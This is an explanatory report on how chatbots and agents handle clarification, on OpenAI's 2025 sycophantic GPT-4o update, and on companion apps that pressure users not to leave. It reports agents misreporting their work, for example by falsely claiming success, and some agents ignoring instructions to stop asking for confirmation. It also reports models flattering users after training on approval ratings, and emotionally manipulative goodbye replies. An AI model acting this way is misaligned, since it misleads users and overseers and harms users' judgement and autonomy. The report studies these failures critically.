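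GPT-4 then labelled three kinds of message in both sets. A clarifying question checks something the other person has said, such as "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up question asks for more, such as "Are you happy about the new position?" An acknowledgement does nothing except signal understanding. GPT-4's labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample. The table gives the share of messages of each kind, with people first and GPT-3.5 second:

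| Setting | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Appeals for charity | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues put the average shortfall at 77.5%, but it varied a lot. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did.

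GPT-3.5 also asked follow-up and clarifying questions in different places than people did. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with people averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions and almost exactly 0 for clarifying ones. People's agreement with each other averaged about 0.375 on the emotional-support conversations. That is much higher but still modest, so there is often no single right moment to ask.

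*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat to crowdsourced conversations in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the data.

Their best-known result is that chatbots were three times less likely to clarify than people. The people here are the chatbots' own users, who clarified in 6% of messages, compared with 2% for the chatbots. Human assistants also clarified in 2%, so this result doesn't by itself show that chatbots ask too little. A stronger sign is that users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to chatbots, compared with 3% of messages to human assistants. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did. In conversations with human assistants, users asked 1.7 times as many as the assistants.

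Chatbots often gave more information than the question called for instead of asking a question themselves. They did this in 45% of their messages, while human assistants did it in 5% of theirs. The researchers warn that the collections are difficult to compare directly because the tasks differed.

Early misunderstandings predicted later ones. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a user's message tried to fix a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% if the user's previous message had also done so. For Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. The first misunderstanding may have caused the second, for instance by leaving a wrong assumption in the conversation. But a vague request or a task beyond the chatbot's abilities could have caused both, and the logs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

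The 2025 study also produced a test of 1,740 opening requests, chosen using a model that predicted how the user would continue. Some requests called for a question and others for an answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored 23% on average. They asked the expected question only 2% of the time, so nearly all their points came from requests that needed no question. A small Llama model scored 54% when prompted to ask a question wherever the predictor predicted trouble.

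That predictor was weak, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Some of the test's choices are also debatable. For example, it treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing a clarifying question, but many people would prefer a list of common causes.

Even when users try to repair a conversation themselves, the model may not respond correctly. In *NC-Bench* (2026), seven models scored 35.7% on average in the basic test when asked to repeat something, mostly because they paraphrased instead. When a user corrected a request partway through, some models kept asking for details they already had. A small Qwen model handled only 35% of these corrections, though larger models may do better.

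### Agents that act over many steps

An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or querying a database, so one wrong assumption can make all the later steps wrong. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that they need help. They removed three to five pieces of information from each of 300 software and database tasks, or made them unclear. The agent could ask questions of another language model playing a colleague, which answered only when a question was about one of those pieces.

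The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, first with all the information supplied and then when the agent had to ask for it:

| Model | Database tasks | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 5.3% | 67.3% / 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 17.3% | 67.3% / 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 35.3% | 84.7% / 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 39.3% | 69.1% / 9.4% |

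These drops look especially steep because an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41% of the time. But no model came near 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, resolving 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14%.

When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not explore the database, it resolved only 11% of the gaps. Most gaps became apparent only after the work began, so a list of questions at the start would not have solved the problem.

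Waiting has a cost too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that takes 30 steps to build a table before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. They express the cost of delay as a limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 70% of the assistant's actions depended on whether the woman wanted a meal or a meeting room, her answer now has at most 30% of its initial value.

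To measure this, Gulati and colleagues removed information from tasks and supplied it at set points. In one group of tasks, which required agents to use various software tools, it mattered a great deal whether the gap concerned the goal or an input, such as which data to use:

| When the information arrived | Goal missing: success | Input missing: success |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
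| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent should therefore settle the goal almost at once but can leave some details until later. On code-repair tasks where the missing information was a rule or limit, agents that received it 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never received it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

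When the models could decide for themselves whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked at least one in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session and Claude asked its first halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because every task was missing something, although agents could complete some of the tasks anyway.

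Similar misunderstandings occur in developers' real sessions with coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 16,118 breakdowns that led the developer to object in 20,574 sessions. In 27% of these breakdowns, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, often because the request left out something important. One agent took "pagination" to mean a page that scrolls forever, when the developer wanted numbered pages.

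Only 9% of the breakdowns were visibly resolved, and in 91% of those cases the developer had to correct the agent. The researchers found the breakdowns by looking for objections, which helps explain the second figure. They could not count guesses that turned out right, or mistakes that developers fixed themselves without objecting.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own model to classify the data, and it cautions that Claude Code may not ask at the right moments.

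### Why training may discourage questions

Companies often train chatbots on comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two replies. Suppose a user asks for a CV. One reply is a complete CV with invented details, and the other asks about the user's last job. The complete CV looks more helpful, and the judge never sees the better CV that the chatbot could have written after the user answered. Thousands of such choices could teach a model to guess details instead of asking for them.

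Shaikh and colleagues looked for this in a 2023 study. In UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons between replies, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. They then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on these preferences and tested it at ten points during training. The longer it trained, the less closely its timing of questions and acknowledgements matched people's, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. Earlier training on example conversations showed no such effect. Llama models also matched human conversations less closely after training on preferences from real people.

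There is stronger evidence that language models ask questions in the wrong places than that they ask fewer questions. After preference training, Mistral's rate of follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0%, but its rate of clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a change well within the margin of error. The models tested were also small by today's standards.

Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't work well. With such a prompt, GPT-3.5's follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, above the human supporters' 27.9%, and it placed its clarifying questions no better than chance. Trinh and colleagues had more success by changing the reward, training a 32-billion-parameter model to find gaps without asking irrelevant questions. The model completed more tasks, including in a field it had not trained on.

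### The case against asking

Trinh and colleagues penalised irrelevant questions because using an agent that asks fifty of them can take longer than doing the work by hand. Under their scoring, an agent that asks fifty questions to resolve four of five gaps gets only 14.5%. Some users don't want even a few questions. Tang and colleagues found that some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them to stop, and counted this as a failure to follow instructions.

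The user may also not know the answer to a question. According to earlier research by Tang and colleagues, developers rarely give a full specification at the start and often change direction when they see what the agent has produced. The woman booking lunch may not realise she wants somewhere quiet until she sees a photograph of a crowded bar. In that case, she and the assistant would learn more from three suggested restaurants than from the question "What kind of atmosphere would you like?"

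This partly justifies guessing, provided the user can easily reject the guess. It may also excuse some of the long answers in the chatbot logs, since covering two possible meanings gives the user more to read but saves them a turn. Questions can also draw out sensitive information the system doesn't need, according to both of the grounding studies.

### Agreeing on the task, the method and the result

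Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, divide the problem into three agreements between a user and an AI system. "Specification alignment" concerns what the user wants, "process alignment" how the system will do it, and "evaluation alignment" how the user checks and understands the result. An interface can support each of them without putting every question into words:

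| Agreement | Possible interface | For the Friday booking |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | An editable plan | She changes "one person" to "four" before the assistant books |
| How the system will do it | Visible progress, with a way to step in | She sees it searching one booking site and adds another |
| How the user checks the result | A comparison of changes | Her calendar shows the new booking and the meeting it moved |

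Terry and colleagues accept that a system can act first and then show how it interpreted the request, since code that is nearly right may be quicker to edit than a specification. But if an action is expensive, dangerous or impossible to undo, they want the user to be able to check the interpretation beforehand. Whether the deposit on a restaurant table needs that check may depend on whether the restaurant refunds it.

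A system by Liu and colleagues gives spreadsheet users something close to an editable plan. A user types a request, a language model turns it into code, and a separate step translates the code into pseudocode, a plain-language outline of what the code does. The user never sees the code. If the outline is wrong, the user edits it and sends it back, and the model writes new code.

In Liu and colleagues' user study, participants found the outline useful for understanding what the code was doing and for fixing errors, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in mistakes. A clear strength of the design is that it translates code into pseudocode by fixed rules. If a language model wrote the outline freely, it could describe a step that the code didn't contain, and the user would approve a plan that the system wasn't following.

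Progress displays carry the same risk. In 23% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found, the agent misreported its own work, for example by wrongly claiming success. A progress display should therefore show test results and changed files as well as the agent's account of them.

People seem to step in when they can. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving every action to watching for problems. The people who keep using the product may also have been different from the start.

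### Whether chat is the right form

Menus and buttons show people what a program can do. Designers call these cues affordances, and Terry and colleagues attribute some of the trouble people have with chatbots to a lack of them. An empty text box doesn't show whether the assistant can see a user's calendar or pay a deposit. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), users do much of the adapting by learning to phrase requests in ways that agents handle well.

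People can also agree about something faster when they can both look at it than when they rely on words alone. In *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004) had pairs of people build a puzzle with no shared view of it, a shared view that updated immediately, or one that updated after a delay. A shared view let partners see the state of the task and understand each other with less effort. A map could similarly help a user show what "near the office" means, since dragging a circle is easier than explaining which side of the river counts as near.

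Chat has advantages, though. Users can make requests that no designer foresaw, such as "somewhere my mother can manage the stairs", and they don't have to learn where the right menu is. Chat also suits people who can't yet describe what they want. Clark and Brennan observed that speakers in this position offer a provisional description and let their partner help improve it. This is hard to do with a form that requires a date, time and number of guests. A written conversation also stays on the screen, so users can check what they asked for.

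The choice need not be permanent. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan imagines two people, Don and Michael, arranging by email to meet at a restaurant. If Michael doesn't reply in time, Don may telephone him. An assistant could also switch, taking the woman's request in words and answering with a map, a proposed time and a "Book" button. She could still use the text box to ask about the stairs.

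## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can develop when agreement earns good ratings in training, so a chatbot's "yes, exactly" may not be the sign of understanding that it usually is from a person.

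The update changed GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, credited to Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

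### How the update passed its tests

To make a chat model, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals are based on criteria such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

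The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

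Before the release, the update went through several checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, comparing versions on a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers found it slightly off |
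| Sycophancy test | – | None in the release process |

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts ratings.

The update had good metrics, and OpenAI released it despite its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

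OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reported a clearer warning, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to The Decoder's summary of the Times report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone called the new version too sycophantic, but managers approved it because people in the A/B test came back more often.

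The problem also seems to be older than the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated copy of the Times article, describes emails Sam Altman received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder adds that the version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too.

### How a thumbs-up can teach flattery

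A feedback button records approval at one moment. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her business plan and it calls the plan brilliant. She may press thumbs-up right away, before she learns whether the business makes money. If the business fails a year later, she is unlikely to change her rating.

The training process receives a user's thumbs-up but not the reason for it. If users approve of pleasing replies more often than accurate ones, the next version will write more pleasing replies, and its ratings can keep improving while its advice gets worse.

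How far this goes depends on the weight that approval has among the other signals. Suppose training uses just two, quality and approval, each scored from 0 to 1. A candid reply to the business plan scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Their combined scores are:

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
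| 33.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

In this hypothetical example, training favours the candid reply until approval makes up a third of the score, after which it favours the flattering one. A modest change in weights could therefore produce a marked change in behaviour. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle.

Dropping the buttons from training would also lose useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tests for sycophancy across the stages of training, disputes that they are. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally does so.

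### How often chatbots take the user's side

Chatbots were siding with their users well before the April update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 language models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. It used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

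The best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is easy to misread, because the 49 is a difference in percentage points. It also leaves out every reply that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user had done. The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives the counts for the advice requests, which work out as follows for people and three of the models:

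| | Endorsed the user | Did not endorse | Implicit or neutral | Endorsed, as a share of clear verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |

Across all 11 models, the last column averages about 87%, which is 48 points above the figure for people. If the models had endorsed users 49% more often than people did, their rate would have been only 58%. On the Reddit posts, the gap was 51 points. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives 49% as the average for the advice and Reddit prompts. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, again counting only clear verdicts.

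The table also shows that GPT-4o differed from people more in how seldom it told users they were wrong than in how often it endorsed them. GPT-5 differed on both. Even counting neutral replies, nine of the 11 models still explicitly endorsed users more often than people did.

The Reddit result is weaker evidence. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models had to choose between two verdicts, and random guessing would have favoured the poster half the time. Their 51% could therefore reflect poor judgement of such disputes as well as flattery.

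The human replies to the advice requests came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists. The people who wrote them were strangers with nothing to lose by being blunt, and a friend might have been gentler. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They chose outsiders because many users regard AI as a neutral outside opinion.

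### What agreement did to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

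The table shows how far agreeing replies, compared with disapproving ones, moved people's answers on a seven-point scale. Repair means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
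| Real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Of the people who had read an agreeing reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75% of the others. People who read agreeing replies also rated them 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, people were 13% more likely to say they would use the agreeing chatbot again.

The experiments compared the agreeing chatbot with one instructed to view the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and included no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from people who felt guilty after being scolded. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that readers often took neutral replies as approval. They also chose ambiguous real conflicts, so someone who became less willing to apologise was not necessarily making a mistake. Participants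 gave their ratings straight after the conversation, before they had a chance to make up with a partner or a friend.

Sycophancy does not seem to distort every kind of decision. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that chatbots that researchers had made more sycophantic than usual did not polarise people's choices.

### Whether the update was manipulation

Of the four criteria from the first section (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), the update most clearly meets incentive, because training rewarded the model for winning approval and flattery won it. OpenAI's description and Cheng and colleagues' experiments also provide reasonable evidence of harm.

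Whether the flattery was covert is harder to judge. Users could see it, and many complained within days. But OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and users could not see from a reply how ratings had shaped it. They may also not have noticed how the flattery affected them. Dan Jurafsky, senior author of the *Science* paper, told Stanford that people know chatbots flatter them, but not that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Participants in that study rated the agreeing and disapproving chatbots as equally objective.

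In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, on the company's forum, a user wrote, "That's not refinement. That's manipulation." Carroll and colleagues' criteria give this view some support because they do not depend on what the designers intended.

Under Susser and colleagues' definition, however, the update was not manipulative, because manipulation requires steering another person's decision on purpose. OpenAI wrote that it wanted a more intuitive personality, and it wasn't trying to lead users to any particular decision. On this account, the update was a faulty product that unintentionally exploited a human weakness.

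The second verdict is more convincing than the first if OpenAI's account is complete. It is much less convincing if the Times is right that managers had heard the model was sycophantic and released it because people kept coming back. In that case, they would have chosen the influence for its effect, even if they did not care what users decided. A company that trains on the same signal today has less excuse because it knows what happened in April 2025.

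### How co-pilots learn to challenge a captain

Airlines had to deal with people agreeing too readily with each other. In March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in fog at Tenerife without clearance and hit a Pan Am 747 that was still on the runway, killing 583 people. The KLM flight engineer had asked whether the Pan Am plane was clear of the runway, but the captain dismissed the question and nobody pursued it. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* notes that investigators cited the junior crew's reluctance to challenge the captain as a contributing factor.

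Accidents like this led airlines to adopt crew resource management, which trains junior pilots to speak up and captains to listen. A typical exercise teaches a co-pilot to name the problem, propose an action and ask for a response. A vague objection, such as the calls to descend made aboard Air France 447, is easier to ignore.

The evidence for the training is good but incomplete. Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of it in 2001 and found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour. They could not establish whether it made flying safer. Accidents have become rarer since the 1970s, but aircraft and warning systems have also improved, so the trend does not show whether the training helped.

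Like a good co-pilot, an assistant should hold its position when the user pushes back without a good reason. Suppose the chatbot warns the man with the headache about ibuprofen, and he replies that his brother takes it with the same tablets and is fine. A sycophantic assistant would withdraw the warning, but a better one would explain that his brother may have healthier kidneys and suggest ringing the pharmacist before he takes anything. If he then named his tablets and they were safe with ibuprofen, the assistant should change its answer.

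Quarrels need a different kind of challenge because the assistant has heard only one side. It could ask the user what the other person would say. Cheng and colleagues' agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, which may be one reason people became less willing to apologise. But an assistant that always objected would be no more useful than one that always praised, since its objections would not depend on what the user had done.

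A co-pilot is better placed than such an assistant to challenge a decision. He is also in danger if the captain is wrong, and the captain cannot replace him mid-flight with someone more agreeable. A chatbot user who dislikes being challenged can switch to a competitor's app.

### Remedies, and the users who wanted the warmth back

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release and to let volunteers try some versions early. It also said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when the A/B test looked good.

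The release tests are the most promising of these because they measure flattery directly. The company could repeat its original mistake if it measures long-term satisfaction by whether people return. Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to go back to the chatbot that agreed with them, and the company reportedly approved the April update because of return visits.

OpenAI also promised a choice of personalities, and some users wanted a warmer one. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many people complained that the new model was cold, and some described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. These users had a fair point, since someone can want a chatbot to be kind without wanting it to tell them they are always right.

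It is uncertain whether designers can make a chatbot friendly without also making it agree with users more. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a friendlier tone did not significantly change people's judgement of the dispute, which suggests that tone and agreement are separate. But *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research showing that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that offers a friendly setting should therefore test whether it changes the advice as well as the wording.

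Simple instructions to the model may help. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical, according to Stanford. Warning users seems to help less. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* cites another paper, which found that labels changed how people saw sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them.

Whether newer models are less sycophantic depends on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used older tests, such as whether a model retracts an answer when the user objects, and found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. It concluded that these tests had become too easy for recent models and turned to *ELEPHANT* (2025), which measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. In the original *ELEPHANT* study, 11 models did this 45 percentage points more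 than people did.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, found that every model it tested gave more considerations for the user's view than against it, with no significant trend in either direction from 2024 onwards.

Anthropic's automated audit scored its models only on unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition, using a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60 and the earlier Opus 5 averaged 1.77, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). Each average covers roughly 4,000 test investigations. The company was grading its own products, and a reply that quietly accepts the user's side of a quarrel might still score well on this measure.

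Results can also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies from the chat product with those from the developer API, which researchers often prefer because it is easier to automate. If the two differ, as the title indicates, release tests should use the finished product, with the system prompt and memory that its users will have.

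## Companion apps that resist a goodbye, and tools that warn users

OpenAI built GPT-4o as a general assistant, but some people came to treat it as a friend. Companion apps sell that kind of friendship. Each user gets a chatbot with a name and a personality, and the longer people stay, the more the company usually earns from subscriptions, advertising or paid extras.

Some people say goodbye to a companion app before closing it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three collections of chatbot conversations for phrases such as "gtg" or "talk to you later" and found them in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the collection. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay.

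### How six apps answered a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read each reply to the goodbye and decided whether it used emotional pressure to keep the user there.

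Such replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. Across the other five apps the average was 37.4%, divided among six tactics:

| Tactic | Example | Share of the five apps' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 12.8% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 7.9% |
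| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 7.4% |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 5.8% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 5.0% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 1.2% |

(The shares add up to more than 37.4% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

The most common tactic is also the most debatable, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without meaning to manipulate anyone. But even if every such reply were harmless, at least 24.6% of the five apps' replies still contained another tactic.

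The test can't show why the apps behave this way, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. Character.ai offers millions of characters written by its users, and some may be clingy because their authors wrote them that way. A company might also have told or trained its model to keep people from leaving, or the model might have learned to do this without anyone intending it.

Flourish shows that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without manipulating the user. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, so its true rate of manipulative replies is probably below 1.5%. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and sold no premium extras at the time. One app isn't enough to show which of these differences matters.

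### How long people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues built a companion called Jessie on GPT-4 to test whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to it for 15 minutes. A pop-up then marked the end of their minimum time, and they had to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

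In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two:

| Reply to the goodbye | Time before leaving | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
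| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting significantly longer than the polite farewell did. The paper's summary puts the largest effect at "up to 14×", but that is a multiple of a very small number of messages. The most effective reply added about 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation.

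One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers used the pop-up to tell participants to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to go on talking. But the researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

If people had enjoyed the extra time, a company could say it had only given them what they wanted. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked participants how much enjoyment, guilt, curiosity and anger they felt after Jessie's reply, and tested which of these feelings explained the longer stays.

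Curiosity explained part of the effect when Jessie claimed to have one more thing to say. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people typed a retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, supported the result for curiosity. The "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed between 56 and 58 whichever reply people got. The reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

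This evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence that people stayed. The researchers chose which reply each person saw but not who felt angry, and people reported their feelings only afterwards. The result for guilt may also not hold outside the laboratory, because someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year might feel they owe it more than someone who met it 15 minutes ago.

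Some people stayed out of politeness, a motive the questionnaire did not cover. Of those who kept writing, 43% replied courteously, including some whose companion had just pretended to grab them by the arm. One of these users offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

### What the tactics cost the company

People who read about the fictional app were more inclined to quit it, warn others about it and hold the company legally liable when it answered a goodbye with pleading or restraint. The "one more thing" reply had no significant effect on any of these, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

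The tactic that kept people longest therefore also did the company the least harm. Complaints and lost customers may push companies to drop the crudest pleas, but they give companies little reason to drop that tactic.

These were stated intentions about an app that nobody had used. Someone attached to a real companion app might stay for years despite finding its pleading messages tiresome, or might leave over a hook that seemed harmless when read once.

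### How a conversation differs from a pre-ticked box

Designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that steers users against their own interests. A familiar example is a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. Every customer sees the same box, and a regulator can screenshot it.

Chatbot products also have dark patterns built into their interfaces. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) quote a 2025 message from Character.AI warning people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session, but Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) point out in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* that its pop-up showed "Keep chatting" on a large black button and the exit option, "This was helpful", in small text.

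A companion app can tailor its pleas to what a user has told it, for example that she hates letting people down. In a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, Joshi and colleagues found no evidence that companies deliberately target users at vulnerable moments. But they warn that a system trained to maximise engagement might learn to do so.

A chatbot also has no standard screen to inspect, because each user gets different replies. Suppose an inspector says goodbye to Chai ten times. If 13.5% of its replies are manipulative and the replies are independent, the chance that none of the ten is manipulative is 0.865^10, or 23%. The inspector would need 21 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one manipulative reply, and many more to estimate how common such replies are.

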